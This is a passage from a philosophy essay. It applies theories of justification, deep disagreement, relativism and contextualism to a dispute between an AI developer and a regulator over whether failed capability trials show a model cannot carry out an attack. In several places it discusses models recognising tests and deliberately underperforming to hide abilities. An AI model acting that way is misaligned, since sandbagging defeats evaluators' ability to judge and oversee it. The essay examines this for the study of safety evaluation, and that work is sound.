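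Unlike Norman, who has only a conviction, the regulator has test results that she can examine and explain to others. But she also believes that the tests do not work, while Norman has no opinion about clairvoyance. One could therefore side with the reliabilists about Norman and still deny that the regulator's belief would be justified. Another of BonJour's clairvoyants, Samantha, is a closer parallel to the regulator with the misleading report. *Unreasonable knowledge* (Lasonen Aarnio, 2010) recounts how Samantha continues to believe that the President is in New York despite news reports and apparently live television footage placing him in Washington.

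Many reliabilists have responded by adding a condition. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology*, Alvin Goldman and others require that the person not believe, or not justifiably believe, that she formed her belief unreliably. Both versions rule out justification in the case of the misleading report, because the regulator's distrust of the tests is justified. In the case of the mistaken rule, her distrust prevents justification under the first version, but under the second it does so only if the distrust is justified.

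Reliabilists also have to say which method of forming beliefs she used. Reading test results may be reliable, but believing them after concluding that the tests are worthless probably is not, because people who conclude this are often right. Both descriptions fit what she did, and reliabilists have no agreed way to choose between them.

### Doubts she has and doubts she ought to have

Philosophers use the word "defeater" for both facts and states of mind. An unknown fact can prevent a justified true belief from being knowledge. In an example of Goldman's, Henry looks at a real barn in a district that, unknown to him, is full of papier-mâché fakes. His belief that he sees a barn is true and justified, but most philosophers deny that he knows it, because he could easily have been looking at a fake. A state of mind, such as a doubt, can instead remove or weaken the justification itself, and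 the regulator's rejection of the developer's standards might do this.

Defeaters can themselves be defeated. If the laboratory discovered the clerk's error and sent a correction, the regulator could again be justified in believing the developer's conclusion. She would still be right that the original report recorded nine failures, but that fact would no longer count against the tests.

Jennifer Lackey distinguishes the doubts and beliefs a person has from those she ought to have, given the evidence available to her. On Lackey's account, either kind can defeat the justification for a belief if it indicates that the belief is false or unreliably formed. The regulator who received the misleading report doubts the tests and ought to. The regulator with the mistaken rule has a doubt she ought not to have. An official who received the misleading report but dismissed it because he was keen to approve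 the model would have no doubt, although he ought to. All three would lack justification for believing the conclusion, but only the first would have responded properly to the evidence.

Philosophers disagree about whether an unreasonable doubt can defeat a reasonable belief. Alvin Plantinga thinks it can. If a cognitive disorder made someone believe that his head was made of glass, he would have a defeater for his earlier belief that it was flesh and bone. Alston objects that a defeater must itself have some positive standing, and more than the belief it defeats. On his view, a mistaken rule could not defeat a better-supported belief.

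Michael Bergmann replies that Alston has described how people should revise their beliefs, which is a separate matter from whether a belief is justified in the meantime. Someone who believes, however irrationally, that he is a brain in a vat is not justified in also believing that he has hands, even if the sensible course would be to give up the belief about the vat. For Bergmann, a person has a defeater for a belief if she consciously takes it to be epistemically inappropriate, whether or not she has good reasons for doing so.

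Bergmann's distinction seems right for the mistaken regulator. She should give up her rule, as Alston's view implies, but until she does, she would consider her own belief groundless if she based it on the trials. Her doubt does not make her refusal to believe reasonable, and it gives her no evidence against the conclusion, so a developer could still fairly tell her that she ought to believe it. Anyone could lose her justification by adopting a foolish doubt, but that would not excuse her from accepting the argument.

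Since Bergmann's condition concerns conscious doubts, the regulator might briefly escape it. Alston describes a man with strong evidence that his senses are unreliable who sees a truck coming towards him, forgets his doubts for a moment, and believes a truck is approaching. Alston says the man knows this. A regulator absorbed in the trial results might similarly form the belief before she remembered her rule. On Bergmann's view, her belief could be justified, but only until she consciously applied the rule to it.

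### Knowing something unreasonably

Lasonen Aarnio argues that a person can sometimes keep her knowledge by ignoring misleading evidence. In one of her examples, Suzy sees a red object in ordinary light, and a trustworthy authority then wrongly tells her that red lighting is making everything look red. Most philosophers say that Suzy no longer knows the object is red, even if she still believes it. But if she keeps the belief she formed by looking, she still could not easily have been wrong, because her eyes are good and the light is normal whatever the authority says.

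On this view, Suzy's fault is in how she generally manages her beliefs. Such warnings are often correct, so people who ignore them often end up with false beliefs. A reasonable person therefore adopts a policy of heeding them, even though she will occasionally lose some knowledge as a result. Suzy still has knowledge, although she can be criticized for being unreasonable.

By the same reasoning, a regulator who formed her belief from the trials and kept it after reading the misleading report could know that the model cannot carry out the attack. Lasonen Aarnio sets aside doubts that have no evidence behind them, but if strong misleading evidence need not destroy knowledge, it is hard to see why a mistaken rule would. However, Lasonen Aarnio is defending unreasonable knowledge, so if a justified belief is one that is reasonable to hold, the regulator who read the misleading report could know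 something that she was not justified in believing.

In *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat* (2013), she also questions whether evidence about one's own reasoning can defeat beliefs in the way most philosophers think. Suppose a rule permits belief on certain evidence except when believers have reason to think they are reasoning badly. They could then have reason to doubt that they had applied the exception correctly, which would call for another exception, and so on. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this leads either to a regress or to some rule that nothing can defeat. If such a rule is possible, it is unclear why the original rule could not have been one.

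Sophie Horowitz objects to views that let people hold beliefs they think their evidence does not support. Her objection applies to the regulator roughly as follows. Suppose the regulator uses the tests on twenty new models and believes every result, while still thinking the tests are worthless. She could compare each result with her belief about that model, find that they always match, and conclude that the tests have a perfect record. This reasoning is absurd, because she has no independent check on any of the results. A defender of unreasonable knowledge can call it unreasonable too, but would still have to explain why someone who knows all twenty results cannot use them in this way.

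### Whether a mistake about rationality can be rational

Titelbaum, in *Rationality's Fixed Point*, argues that a false belief about what rationality requires is always a rational mistake. His starting point is the Akratic Principle, which holds that nobody can rationally have an attitude while believing that rationality forbids it in her situation. A regulator who believed the developer's conclusion because of the trials, while thinking that she had no right to believe it, would violate this principle. Titelbaum's argument can be applied to her mistaken rule:

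1. Suppose her evidence requires her to believe the conclusion, but also permits her to think that rationality forbids this belief.
2. If she then thinks the belief forbidden and does not hold it, she lacks a belief that her evidence requires.
3. If she thinks the belief forbidden and holds it anyway, she violates the Akratic Principle.
4. So the supposition is false. Evidence that requires the belief cannot also permit her to think it forbidden.

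Learning the rule from an eminent statistician would not help her. Titelbaum considers the principle that people may always believe what an authority tells them. If an authority told her never to believe what authorities say, the principle would permit her to believe this, even though the belief implies that she should not hold it. He concludes that principles about testimony need an exception for false claims about what rationality requires. Those who disagree might say that the statistician's teaching makes it rational for her to believe the rule and follow it, which is close to Foley's view. They might instead say that the teaching makes it rational to believe the rule but not to follow it, which would require giving up the Akratic Principle.

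Titelbaum restricts his thesis to truths that people can know a priori, without relying on experience. The regulator who trusts the misleading report is wrong about an empirical matter, how often the tests miss a dangerous model, so he can accept that her mistake is rational. The rule that failure never supports a claim of inability is plausibly an a priori mistake, so his thesis would cover it. Objections to a safety argument often rest on both empirical and a priori claims. Someone who considers behavioural tests insufficient may rely on an estimate of how often models underperform on purpose and on a principle about how much this matters. If only her estimate were wrong, the thesis would not show that she was irrational.

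Titelbaum's most likely explanation for his thesis is that everyone has a priori justification for the truth about what rationality requires, and that no empirical evidence can outweigh it. In *It's OK to Make Mistakes*, Field (2017) finds this poorly supported, because philosophers who believe in a priori justification usually allow that other considerations can defeat it. She also points out that skilled people often have false beliefs about how they do what they do well. An inspector may judge test evidence very well but be badly wrong about how she does it. Field sees no clear reason to count such a person as less rational than someone who judges equally well but has no theory of how. She adds that if the Akratic Principle leads to a conclusion as surprising as Titelbaum's, perhaps philosophers should give up the principle.

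If Field is right that a mistaken rule can be rational, that alone would not justify the regulator in believing the conclusion while she thinks the trials give her no reason to, unless the Akratic Principle is also false. If Titelbaum is right instead, she cannot be fully rational while she keeps the rule, whether or not she believes the conclusion. On either view, even if the evidence supports the developer's conclusion, the regulator may still be unable to believe it justifiably until she changes her mind about the standard.

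### A regulator who withholds belief

A regulator who rejects the developer's standard will probably withhold belief, and so believe neither that the model can carry out the attack nor that it cannot. She then has no belief that could be unjustified, but withholding may still be unreasonable. Withholding is clearly reasonable after the misleading report. It is harder to defend with the mistaken rule, because she is declining to believe what her evidence supports. She could still accept the conclusion, without believing it, when deciding on a licence.

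The table shows what follows from each view. The middle columns cover a regulator who rejects the standard but believes the conclusion because of the trials.

| View | Justified after the misleading report? | Justified despite the mistaken rule? | If she withholds belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence-first | No: the report undercuts the trials | Disputed: she has the support but may be unable to base a belief on it properly | Reasonable after the report; with the rule, out of line with her evidence |
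| Foley (rationality) | No | Only if she would give up the rule on deep reflection | Reasonable, unless deep reflection would change her mind |
| Simple reliabilism | Yes | Yes | She misses a justified belief |
| Reliabilism with Goldman's condition | No | Yes, if only justified distrust defeats; otherwise no | Reasonable after the report; with the rule, it depends on the same point |
| Lackey | No: she has a doubt and ought to have it | No: she has a doubt, though she ought not to | Reasonable after the report; with the rule, the result of a doubt she ought not to have |
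| Bergmann | No, while she consciously thinks the belief inappropriate | No, for the same reason | She avoids an unjustified belief, but the rule may still be unreasonable |
| Lasonen Aarnio | She may know, but unreasonably | Probably the same | Reasonable after the report, though she may miss knowledge in either case |
| Titelbaum (rationality) | No | No, while she keeps the rule | Rational after the report; with the rule, still a rational mistake |

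## Whether there is a fact about whose standards are right

The regulator who thinks that failed trials can never support a claim of inability is mistaken only if standards of evidence can be mistaken. Epistemic relativists deny that standards can be mistaken in any absolute sense. They hold that beliefs are justified only relative to a system of standards, and that no system is more correct than all the others. On this view, the 300 trials justify the conclusion by the developer's standards but not by the regulator's, and there is no further fact about whether they justify it. The usual argument for relativism starts from disputes that seem impossible to settle on neutral grounds. It therefore matters whether disputes about AI safety are like that, and whether relativism would follow if they were.

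### Disputes without common ground

Most arguments rely on shared assumptions that nobody states. In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985, reprinted 2005), Fogelin imagines a man who explains his route by saying that he wants to pick up the fish last. Someone might reply that the ice cream will melt. Both take for granted where the shops are and that nobody wants rotten fish. Fogelin calls an exchange normal if the two sides share many beliefs and preferences, along with procedures for resolving disagreements. If they disagree about a baseball player's results last year, they can look them up, and arguing with someone who distrusted record books in general would waste time. Even calling someone stubborn requires common ground, because a stubborn person resists reasons that he would accept elsewhere.

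In a deep disagreement, two people lack common ground because their basic principles conflict. They can be unbiased, consistent and careful, answer the ordinary criticisms and agree on the facts, and still disagree. In one of Fogelin's examples, the dispute over affirmative action quotas, opponents assume that only individuals have moral claims, while supporters assume that one social group can have a claim against another. Fogelin sees no way to adjudicate between them, and he concludes that some disagreements by their nature cannot be resolved rationally, which leaves only persuasion. He does not claim that such disagreements are common, and he distinguishes them from disagreements that are merely heated.

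Henderson (2020), in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, distinguishes two readings of this pessimism. Epistemologists have tended to blame the nature of the framework principles, which they think makes rational argument impossible, while argumentation theorists have tended to blame a lack of common ground. The second reading leaves more hope for a licensing dispute, because a developer and a regulator who share too little common ground today could develop more, for example by testing models together.

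Lynch (2010), in *Epistemic circularity and epistemic disagreement*, offers a more exact account. Melchior (2024), in *The Methodologically Flawed Discussion about Deep Disagreement*, quotes his four conditions, which are roughly these:

1. Common goal: the parties want the same thing from their inquiry, such as true beliefs.
2. Competition: their principles favour different methods as the most reliable on some subject, and these methods can produce incompatible beliefs.
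3. No arbiter: no further principle that both accept would settle the disagreement.
4. Circularity: the only arguments that can justify the disputed principles are epistemically circular.

### Circular defences

An argument is logically circular if its conclusion is also one of its premises. In an epistemically circular argument, the conclusion is not a premise, but the person making the argument relies on it in coming to believe the premises. Lynch and Silva (2016), in *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?*, discuss an example from Alston:

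1. On many past occasions, my senses indicated that something was so.
2. On those occasions, it was so.
3. So my senses are generally reliable.

The conclusion follows by ordinary induction, but the speaker has to use her senses to know that the second premise is true. Alston thought the argument could still justify its conclusion. On his view, a belief about one's surroundings is justified if it has an adequate ground, and the perceiver does not first have to be justified in thinking that her senses are reliable. She can therefore be justified in believing both premises and infer the conclusion from them. But he later conceded that the argument does not help someone who is unsure whether the senses are reliable, because it works only if they are.

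Lynch and Silva explain the difficulty by saying that one person gives another a reason only if the other would recognise it as a reason when reasoning consistently from her own principles. Suppose the developer shows that its tests correctly predicted how twenty earlier models would behave. A regulator who rejects every inference from a model's past behaviour will see this as just another record of past behaviour, and drawing a conclusion from it about the next model requires the principle she rejects. She could follow every step, reason correctly from her own principles, and still find no reason to change her mind. So the developer has not given her a reason to trust its principle, though it may be justified in trusting that principle itself.

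Lynch and Silva generalise this into an argument that nobody can defend a basic principle against a challenge. Defending it requires giving the challenger a reason, but only circular arguments can show that a basic principle is true, and a circular argument gives no reason to someone who rejects the principle. They are concerned because people in a civil society should be willing to defend the principles behind their practical decisions, but apparently cannot when those principles are basic. They do not think the argument leads to any interesting scepticism.

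Lynch and Silva also question whether a circular argument can justify its conclusion once a deep disagreement has come to light. They imagine Susan, who trusts her senses in the ordinary way, and Sally, who takes every experience as a sign that she is in a simulation and that things are not as they seem. Sally gets by because she acts as if her experiences were accurate. Each can produce an excellent track record for her own method by using that method. When Susan realises this, she suspends judgement about whether her senses are reliable, and Lynch and Silva think she is blameless. If her circular argument still justified believing that her senses are reliable, and she justifiably thought so, she would be withholding a belief she considered justified. Lynch and Silva regard that as a kind of hypocrisy and always blameworthy. Since they think Susan is blameless, they doubt that circular arguments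 can justify their conclusions in such cases. The argument depends on her being blameless, so someone who thinks she overreacted to Sally can resist it.

An externalist replies differently. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology and Relativism*, a reliabilist can count a principle as justified if it is reliable, whether or not anyone can defend it. Mikkel Gerken's work suggests a limit to this reply. Gerken argues that in conversations where speakers expect one another to back up what they assert, a speaker who cannot give reasons for a claim should not assert it. A licensing review is such a conversation, so a developer might be justified in trusting its tests yet not be entitled to assert to the regulator that they work.

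### How deep safety disputes go

The developer and the regulator share a goal, since both want to know whether the model can carry out the attack, but they may not have competing methods in Lynch's sense. The developer's method can produce the belief that the model cannot carry out the attack. If the regulator merely refuses to draw conclusions from tests, she has no method that could produce the opposite belief. She would have a competing method if, for example, she relied on examining the model's internal workings, which might reveal an ability that the tests had missed.

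They also very probably agree that a good test separates models that have an ability from models that lack it, and this shared principle could help settle the matter. Engineers could train some models to have a harmless ability and hide it during tests, mix them with models that lack the ability, and see whether the developer's tests told them apart. If the tests missed most of the hidden abilities, the developer would have to back down by its own standards. If they found nearly all of them, the regulator would have to explain what else she wanted. She could object that a model trained to hide an ability may differ from one that learned to do so by itself, but the two sides would then be having an ordinary disagreement about how good the evidence was.

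The regulator's claim that behavioural tests can never suffice sounds more like a clash of basic principles, but whether it is one depends on how she defends it. She may argue that a model could recognise a test and hold back, or that nobody could run enough trials to show that a failure is sufficiently rare. The developer can investigate both reasons, and neither presupposes her conclusion, so her defence is not circular. Part of it relies on behavioural tests, since Google used them to find that its models sometimes recognised a simulated scenario. She can consistently use that finding if she holds that a test can reveal an ability but cannot rule one out, though not if she holds that tests reveal nothing about models. If her case rests on the risk of models holding back, a reliable way to detect this would weaken it, so she is claiming only that tests do not suffice yet.

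Her claim would be a basic principle if she kept it no matter what anyone discovered about hidden abilities or the reliability of tests. If she also had a rival method, the dispute would probably meet all of Lynch's conditions.

Most disputes over safety arguments probably do not involve a clash of basic principles. The review of DeepMind's safety case did not, although that is only one example. A dispute can also be intractable without being deep, because the evidence costs too much or because one side stands to lose money. Fogelin adds in a note that deep disagreements can arise from conflicting preferences as well as conflicting beliefs. A developer and a regulator who agreed about all the evidence might still disagree about how small a chance of disaster would justify delaying a useful product, and testing the model would not settle that.

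### From no arbiter to no fact

Relativists do not need deep disputes to be common, because a single one might show that some standards are neither better nor worse than their rivals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relativism*, diversity does not by itself lead to relativism, although one attraction of relativism is that it makes sense of diversity without having to explain who is in error. Relativists need a dispute that cannot be settled on neutral grounds, and the favourite example is the one between Galileo and Cardinal Bellarmine.

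Galileo announced his first discoveries with the telescope in 1610 and later defended Copernicus's theory that the Earth moves round the Sun. Bellarmine, the most important theologian in Rome, objected that the theory contradicted the Bible, and in 1616 the Church suspended Copernicus's book. In *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979), Richard Rorty asked what determines that Scripture is not an excellent source of evidence about the heavens. He argued that people now separate scientific evidence from religion because Galileo won. In Rorty's account, Bellarmine had a different "grid" for deciding what could count as evidence about the planets, and nobody could show that it was worse by any standard available at the time. MacFarlane's *Boghossian, Bellarmine, and Bayes* quotes Rorty asking what could show that this dispute differs in kind from the one between Kerensky and Lenin, political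 rivals in revolutionary Russia.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the relativist's inference, which Harvey Siegel calls "No Neutrality, Therefore Relativism", in roughly these steps:

1. The dispute can have a non-relative resolution only if there is a neutral standard for judging between the two sides' standards.
2. Galileo and Bellarmine had no such standard.
3. So their dispute has no non-relative resolution.
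4. So epistemic relativism is true.

The last step does not follow without an extra premise. The two men had no way to settle the question, but there may still have been a fact to settle. To rule this out, the relativist needs to assume, roughly, that if one standard were more correct than another, somebody could show it by means that both sides accepted. Few people would assume this about other subjects. If two witnesses disagree about whether a door was locked last night, and no remaining evidence could settle it, the door was still either locked or unlocked.

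A relativist can reply that standards are unlike doors, because they are meant to guide belief, and nobody could be guided by a standard whose correctness was impossible to discover. This reply has some force, and even Paul Boghossian, the best-known critic of the relativist's inference, agrees that facts about justification would be of little interest if they were necessarily inaccessible to us. But the reply shows at most that people must be able to discover which standards are correct, and they might do that without being able to prove it to someone who rejects those standards.

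Scepticism would explain the deadlock as well as relativism would. If neither man could defend his standard, perhaps neither was justified. Steven Hales argues for relativism by elimination. He says the parties to a deadlocked dispute can keep arguing until one gives in, compromise, find an ambiguity, become sceptics or become relativists, and he considers relativism the most satisfactory option. J. Adam Carter objects that believing in relativism might end a dispute even if relativism were false.

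Treating each side's claim as relative to its own standards might not end the dispute. Suppose the developer means only that the tests are sufficient by its standards, and the regulator means only that they are insufficient by hers. Then both are right and it is hard to see what they were disagreeing about, but they still have to decide whether the model gets a licence.

### Boghossian's reply and its critics

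In *Fear of Knowledge* (2006), Boghossian reconstructs the dispute as a possible clash between two systems of principles. Galileo relies on observation, deduction and induction. Bellarmine relies on these too, but adds a principle that Boghossian calls Revelation, on which a claim about the heavens has some justification if the Bible presents it as the word of God. Vanrie and Van Dyck (2021), in *Boghossian, Bellarmine, and Galileo*, set out his case against the relativist, which goes roughly as follows:

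1. Each person may use the system of standards he finds himself with, without first showing that it is correct. Boghossian calls this "blind entitlement".
2. Another system gives him legitimate doubt about his own only if it is real, coherent and fundamentally different, with an impressive enough track record.
3. If he met such a system, he might be unable to know which one was correct while the doubt lasted. It would not follow that neither was.
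4. Bellarmine had no such system. If Revelation was one of his basic principles, he let it overrule his eyes about the structure of the heavens but still used them to see that the sun was shining. He had no good reason for treating these differently, so his system was arbitrary.
5. If Revelation was not basic, he thought there was ordinary evidence that the Bible was the word of God. In that case he shared Galileo's basic principles, and the two could argue about the evidence.

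The third step would block the relativist's inference even if Boghossian were wrong about Bellarmine. But Vanrie and Van Dyck point out that Boghossian does not explain how anyone could remove a legitimate doubt, and that he later admitted such a doubt would probably leave us in a "crippling skepticism".

The fourth step relies on a rule that a system must not treat two claims differently unless it recognises a relevant difference between them. The developer could use this rule against the regulator. If she trusts a lock because skilled locksmiths have failed to open it, she needs a reason to dismiss a model's failures in tests as evidence. She may well have one, since a model, unlike a lock, can sometimes recognise a test. But how much that difference matters is an empirical question on which the developer can gather evidence.

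MacFarlane argues that Boghossian's fourth step fails because principles such as Observation and Revelation yield only provisional verdicts, which have to be weighed against one another. Observation and induction also conflict at times, as when someone decides that what he sees is an illusion because it contradicts everything he has seen before. Yet nobody concludes that relying on both is incoherent. A system is incoherent only if its final verdicts conflict. Bellarmine could therefore have held Revelation as a basic principle and weighed it against what he saw.

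MacFarlane also doubts that general principles can yield definite verdicts by themselves. Boghossian's principle of induction permits someone to generalise from a pattern observed "often enough", but how often is enough depends on what that person already believes. MacFarlane cites I. J. Good, who showed that seeing a black raven can count against the claim that all ravens are black. Suppose that, besides a million other birds, the world contains either 100 ravens, all black, or 1,001 ravens, one of them white. A bird picked at random is about ten times as likely to be a black raven in the second case, so picking a black raven is evidence that not all ravens are black.

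Whether 300 failures are often sufficient is the same sort of question. The developer and the regulator could both accept induction and still disagree about the trials, because the regulator thinks models often hide their abilities and the developer thinks they rarely do.

If MacFarlane is right, the options are a strong externalism, on which nobody can discover the correct principles by reflection alone, and a moderate relativism, on which justification depends on a person's starting beliefs. Bayesians, who treat degrees of belief as probabilities, can take the second option. Bellarmine was presumably almost certain that the Bible was literally true, so he needed stronger evidence than Galileo did before giving up an Earth-centred universe. Given their different starting beliefs, Bellarmine was no less justified than Galileo. This view still has one absolute rule, for how everyone should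 revise their beliefs. Boghossian says such views are not his target, but MacFarlane thinks they threaten objective justification just as seriously. On the relativist view, the regulator's doubt could be as justified as the developer's confidence. But a relativist about starting points also has to hold that no starting point is more reasonable than another, and the rule for revising beliefs does not establish that.

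### What Bellarmine and Galileo disagreed about

Boghossian repeats a false story that Bellarmine refused to look through the telescope. Vanrie and Van Dyck report that he did look, and that he also asked the Jesuit astronomers of the Collegio Romano for their opinion. Galileo, for his part, accepted the Bible as a source of truth. Kusch, in *Epistemic Relativism and Pluralism*, explains that both men divided claims about nature into proved claims, claims that might yet be proved, and claims beyond proof. If a proved claim contradicted a literal reading of the Bible, both would reinterpret the passage. If a claim beyond proof contradicted it, both would reject the claim. They disagreed about claims that might yet be proved. Bellarmine would treat these as false if they contradicted the literal text, while Galileo wanted the Church to wait. Bellarmine also probably thought that the Earth's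 motion was beyond proof.

This was a respectable opinion at the time. Astronomers had long known that incompatible models could fit the same observations. Galileo had seen Venus go through a full cycle of phases, which indicated that it circled the Sun. But Tycho Brahe's model, in which the planets circled the Sun while the Sun circled a stationary Earth, also predicted the phases. Galileo had no proof that Copernicus was right and Tycho wrong, and trusted that further discoveries would supply it. Bellarmine also went beyond established practice. The Council of Trent had required Catholics to follow the agreed interpretation of the Church Fathers in matters of faith, and he extended this requirement to everything in the Bible on the grounds that God was its author.

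Vanrie and Van Dyck conclude that the two men shared their basic principles but disagreed about how to decide between them in a situation nobody had foreseen. Each extended a common tradition in a reasonable way, and neither could defend his extension without presupposing it. They argue that there was therefore no fact about which man proceeded more rationally. They do think some responses would have been irrational, such as Bellarmine disregarding the telescope altogether. They also leave open whether there are absolute facts about which extensions are rational, so someone could accept their account and still reject the relativism that Boghossian attacks.

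Their account fits the safety dispute better than a clash between whole systems does. The developer and the regulator may both count test results, expert inspection and training records as evidence, but established practice does not settle which should prevail when the system under test may be able to recognise the test. One could reasonably argue from the way engineers test components, and the other from the way inspectors treat a firm that knew they were coming.

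However, Vanrie and Van Dyck's inference needs an extra premise too. Even if neither man could defend his approach without circularity, and their shared tradition gave no clear answer, one approach might still have been better supported, or perhaps both men should have suspended judgement. Vanrie and Van Dyck reply that suspending judgement makes sense when evidence is too weak to decide a question, whereas each man thought the other's evidence irrelevant, but people can be wrong about what is relevant. The history makes it plausible that reasonable people can extend the same standards differently, but it doesn't establish that neither extension was better.

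Kusch defends relativism by arguing that nobody can usefully separate Bellarmine's standards of evidence from his theology, metaphysics and idea of what a proof was. He would count two such systems as fundamentally different if it is hard to imagine a rational defender of one converting a rational defender of the other. A developer and a regulator could differ fundamentally in this sense even if they agreed on every general principle. But the difficulty of converting someone does not show that neither side is more correct.

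The two sides may not be deadlocked. *Incommensurability, Relativism, and the Epistemic Authority of Science* (2014) argues that dialectical arguments can provide non-circular rational support and so block the move to relativism. These arguments typically start from what an opponent already grants. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case could argue this way whenever they found a fault by DeepMind's own standards, and a developer could do the same with a regulator who trusts locks.

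### Deciding without an arbiter

A fact about whose standard is right is of little use to two parties who cannot agree on what it is. Kappel (2012) observes in *The Problem of Deep Disagreement* that, for an externalist, a deep disagreement may be only an unfortunate failure of communication. One side may have justified beliefs but be unable to convey the justification. This becomes a practical problem when the parties have to make a joint decision. Two historians can each keep believing what their own standards support, but a model is either licensed or not, and one side may have to abide by a decision made on grounds it rejects.

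Lynch proposes looking for practical reasons to use a method when neither side can give the other a reason to think it reliable. He imagines a "method game", which resembles John Rawls's thought experiment about choosing principles of justice without knowing one's place in society. The players choose which methods of inquiry to favour, but do not know what their world will be like, which methods are reliable there, or which they will want to use. Lynch argues that they would favour methods that are repeatable, adaptable, public and widespread. A method that only a few people could use or check, such as private revelation, would be a risky choice for anyone who might not be one of them.

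A player who might turn out to be the developer, the regulator or a member of the public would presumably want tests that others could rerun. That would favour the 300 trials if the developer released the tasks and let outsiders use the model. It would count against evidence that only the developer's staff could produce, and equally against a regulator's unexplained intuition.

But a method can have all four of Lynch's virtues and still be unreliable. A model that hides its abilities may keep hiding them however many people rerun the tests. The game therefore gives the regulator a reason to adopt a method, and perhaps to accept its results when deciding on a licence, but no reason to believe those results. The veil may also hide too much. The developer built the model and controls who can examine it, so rules that look fair between equals could favour the developer in practice. The players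 could require developers to give outsiders access, but they would see the need for this only if they knew something about who holds the evidence.

Other philosophers think that the two sides can still resolve the disagreement by adjusting their beliefs. Jonathan Matheson, whom Melchior lists among these optimists, argues that people should give the opinion of an equally well-placed person the same weight as their own. He thinks this can apply even to people who reject each other's basic principles, because a difference in principles does not by itself show that the other person is less likely to be right. If he is correct, the developer and the regulator may both have to become less confident, and perhaps even suspend judgement. Richard Feldman considers suspending judgement the rational response to many supposedly deep disagreements. Doing so would end the disagreement without revealing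 whether the model is dangerous. It would also disadvantage the developer, who would not get a licence if it has to show that its model is safe.

Duncan Pritchard recommends a less direct approach, in which each side looks for beliefs they share and uses them to change the other's wider views. The developer might stop defending its tests for a while and ask the regulator how she decides that other software is safe. If she relies partly on testing, they can start from that.

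Melchior thinks the search for the true nature of deep disagreement is misguided. Philosophers can check a definition of knowledge against how people already use the word, but "deep disagreement" had no established use before Fogelin introduced it as a technical term and stipulated its meaning. The term therefore has no fixed content for philosophers to discover, and intuitions about which disagreements are really deep cannot show that one theory is right. Melchior would drop the term and study particular kinds of disagreement separately, such as those about basic principles of evidence and those that cannot be rationally resolved.

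Lynch's conditions are still a useful checklist, whatever one calls the disputes that meet them. When a regulator rejects a developer's tests, the most useful condition to check is whether the two share a principle that could settle the disagreement.

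## How role, context and the cost of error set the standard

A developer and a regulator who share every principle of reasoning may still require different amounts of evidence, because they do different jobs and answer for different mistakes. Both could be right when the developer says 300 failed trials are enough and the regulator says they are not. Contextualists try to explain this through the meaning of "know". They hold that what it takes for "she knows" to be true depends on the speaker's situation. Philosophers who write about inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence, explain the difference by how serious each mistake would be.

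### The car buyer and the safety engineer

Chen (2025), in *Detangling Safety Knowledge with Contextualism*, a memorandum for NASA, imagines a careful car buyer called John. He reads expert reviews, takes test drives, studies the crash-test results and buys a clunky but reliable car. He says he knows it is safe, and his friends agree. Jeanine, an engineer who designed part of the car's safety system, disagrees. She says John has no real understanding of how the system works. She adds that she does not know the car is safe either, because she designed only one feature and cannot say exactly how it fits with the rest.

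John, the buyer, thinks that he and Jeanine, the expert, both know, while Jeanine thinks that neither does. A third person might defer to experts and say that Jeanine knows but John does not. Chen finds each of these views plausible, although they cannot all be true if "know" means the same thing every time. She sees no reason to accept a fourth view, that John knows and Jeanine does not.

Her solution is that the standard for "know" varies with context, as it does for "flat". A highway across Indiana is flat by the standards of roads, although a dining table is flatter and laboratory glass is flatter still. The philosopher Peter Unger concluded that hardly anything is really flat. David Lewis replied in 1979 that mentioning the table raises the standard, but someone who had already called the highway flat still said something true. Likewise, John may be right when he says he knows the car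 is safe, and Jeanine may be right when she says he doesn't know, because she is using a higher standard.

### Ruling out alternatives

Chen thinks that a higher standard for knowledge requires ruling out more possibilities, not being surer. She follows Lewis's *Elusive Knowledge* (1996), which holds roughly that a person knows something if her evidence rules out every possibility in which it is false, except those the speaker may properly ignore. The possibilities the speaker may not ignore are the relevant alternatives. John has ruled out the possibility that his car did badly in its crash tests. He can ignore the possibility that two safety features interfere with each other in rare conditions, but Jeanine cannot, because her job is to think about such things.

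Lewis also gave rules for what a speaker may ignore. Nobody may ignore the possibility that is in fact the case, so a low standard can never turn a false claim into knowledge. When a mistake would be disastrous, people may ignore very little. And people are not ignoring a possibility if they are paying attention to it. Under this last rule, a regulator who asks whether the model might be underperforming on purpose makes it false to say, in that conversation, that anyone knows the model is harmless, even if she has no evidence that it is holding back. That seems too easy, and a developer could reasonably say that she needs some ground for raising the possibility.

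If the regulator has a ground, the account fits her objection well. A model that could carry out the attack would probably have succeeded at least once in 300 trials if it was trying to, but would have failed every time, as this one did, if it was holding back. If the developer may ignore the possibility that the model was holding back and the regulator may not, "the developer knows" could be true when the developer says it and false when she does.

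Changes to a system, as well as people's roles, affect which alternatives are relevant. Chen describes an aircraft with three computers that back each other up. If they share an operating system, one bug can disable all of them. Separately written software makes that less likely, but each new program can interact with the rest of the aircraft in new ways, so the engineers have more failures to consider. Similarly, an AI developer that retrains its model could not simply reuse its old list of relevant alternatives.

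The account works less well for statistical evidence. A model with a 1% success rate still has about a 5% chance of failing 300 times in a row, so 300 failures do not strictly rule out that rate, and neither would 3,000. A regulator who asks for 459 trials instead of 300 wants to be surer about the same alternative, rather than to rule out a new one. Chen's definition of a standard does not include how sure she must be.

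### Whose context counts

Chen thinks the standard depends on the speaker's context. A natural alternative is that it depends on the context of the person who is said to know. John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley have defended views of this kind, in which knowing something can require more when the knower has more at stake.

Against this, Chen points out that John, the buyer, says Jeanine, the engineer, knows the car is safe, while Jeanine says she does not. If only Jeanine's context matters, they cannot both be right. If John is right, he apparently understands her situation better than she does. If Jeanine is right, and John's own context settles whether he knows, then John knows the car is safe and Jeanine does not, which is the view Chen had set aside. If the speaker's context matters, both can be right.

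Hawthorne or Stanley might accept that a buyer can know what an engineer does not, if much more depends on the engineer's decision. But it is hard to imagine a regulator saying, "The developer knows that the model cannot carry out the attack, but I don't." Nobody can know something false, so if the first half of that sentence is true, the model cannot carry out the attack. The regulator can work this out, so it is unclear why she still does not know. On Chen's view, she would avoid the problem by denying the first half, since by her standard the developer does not know either.

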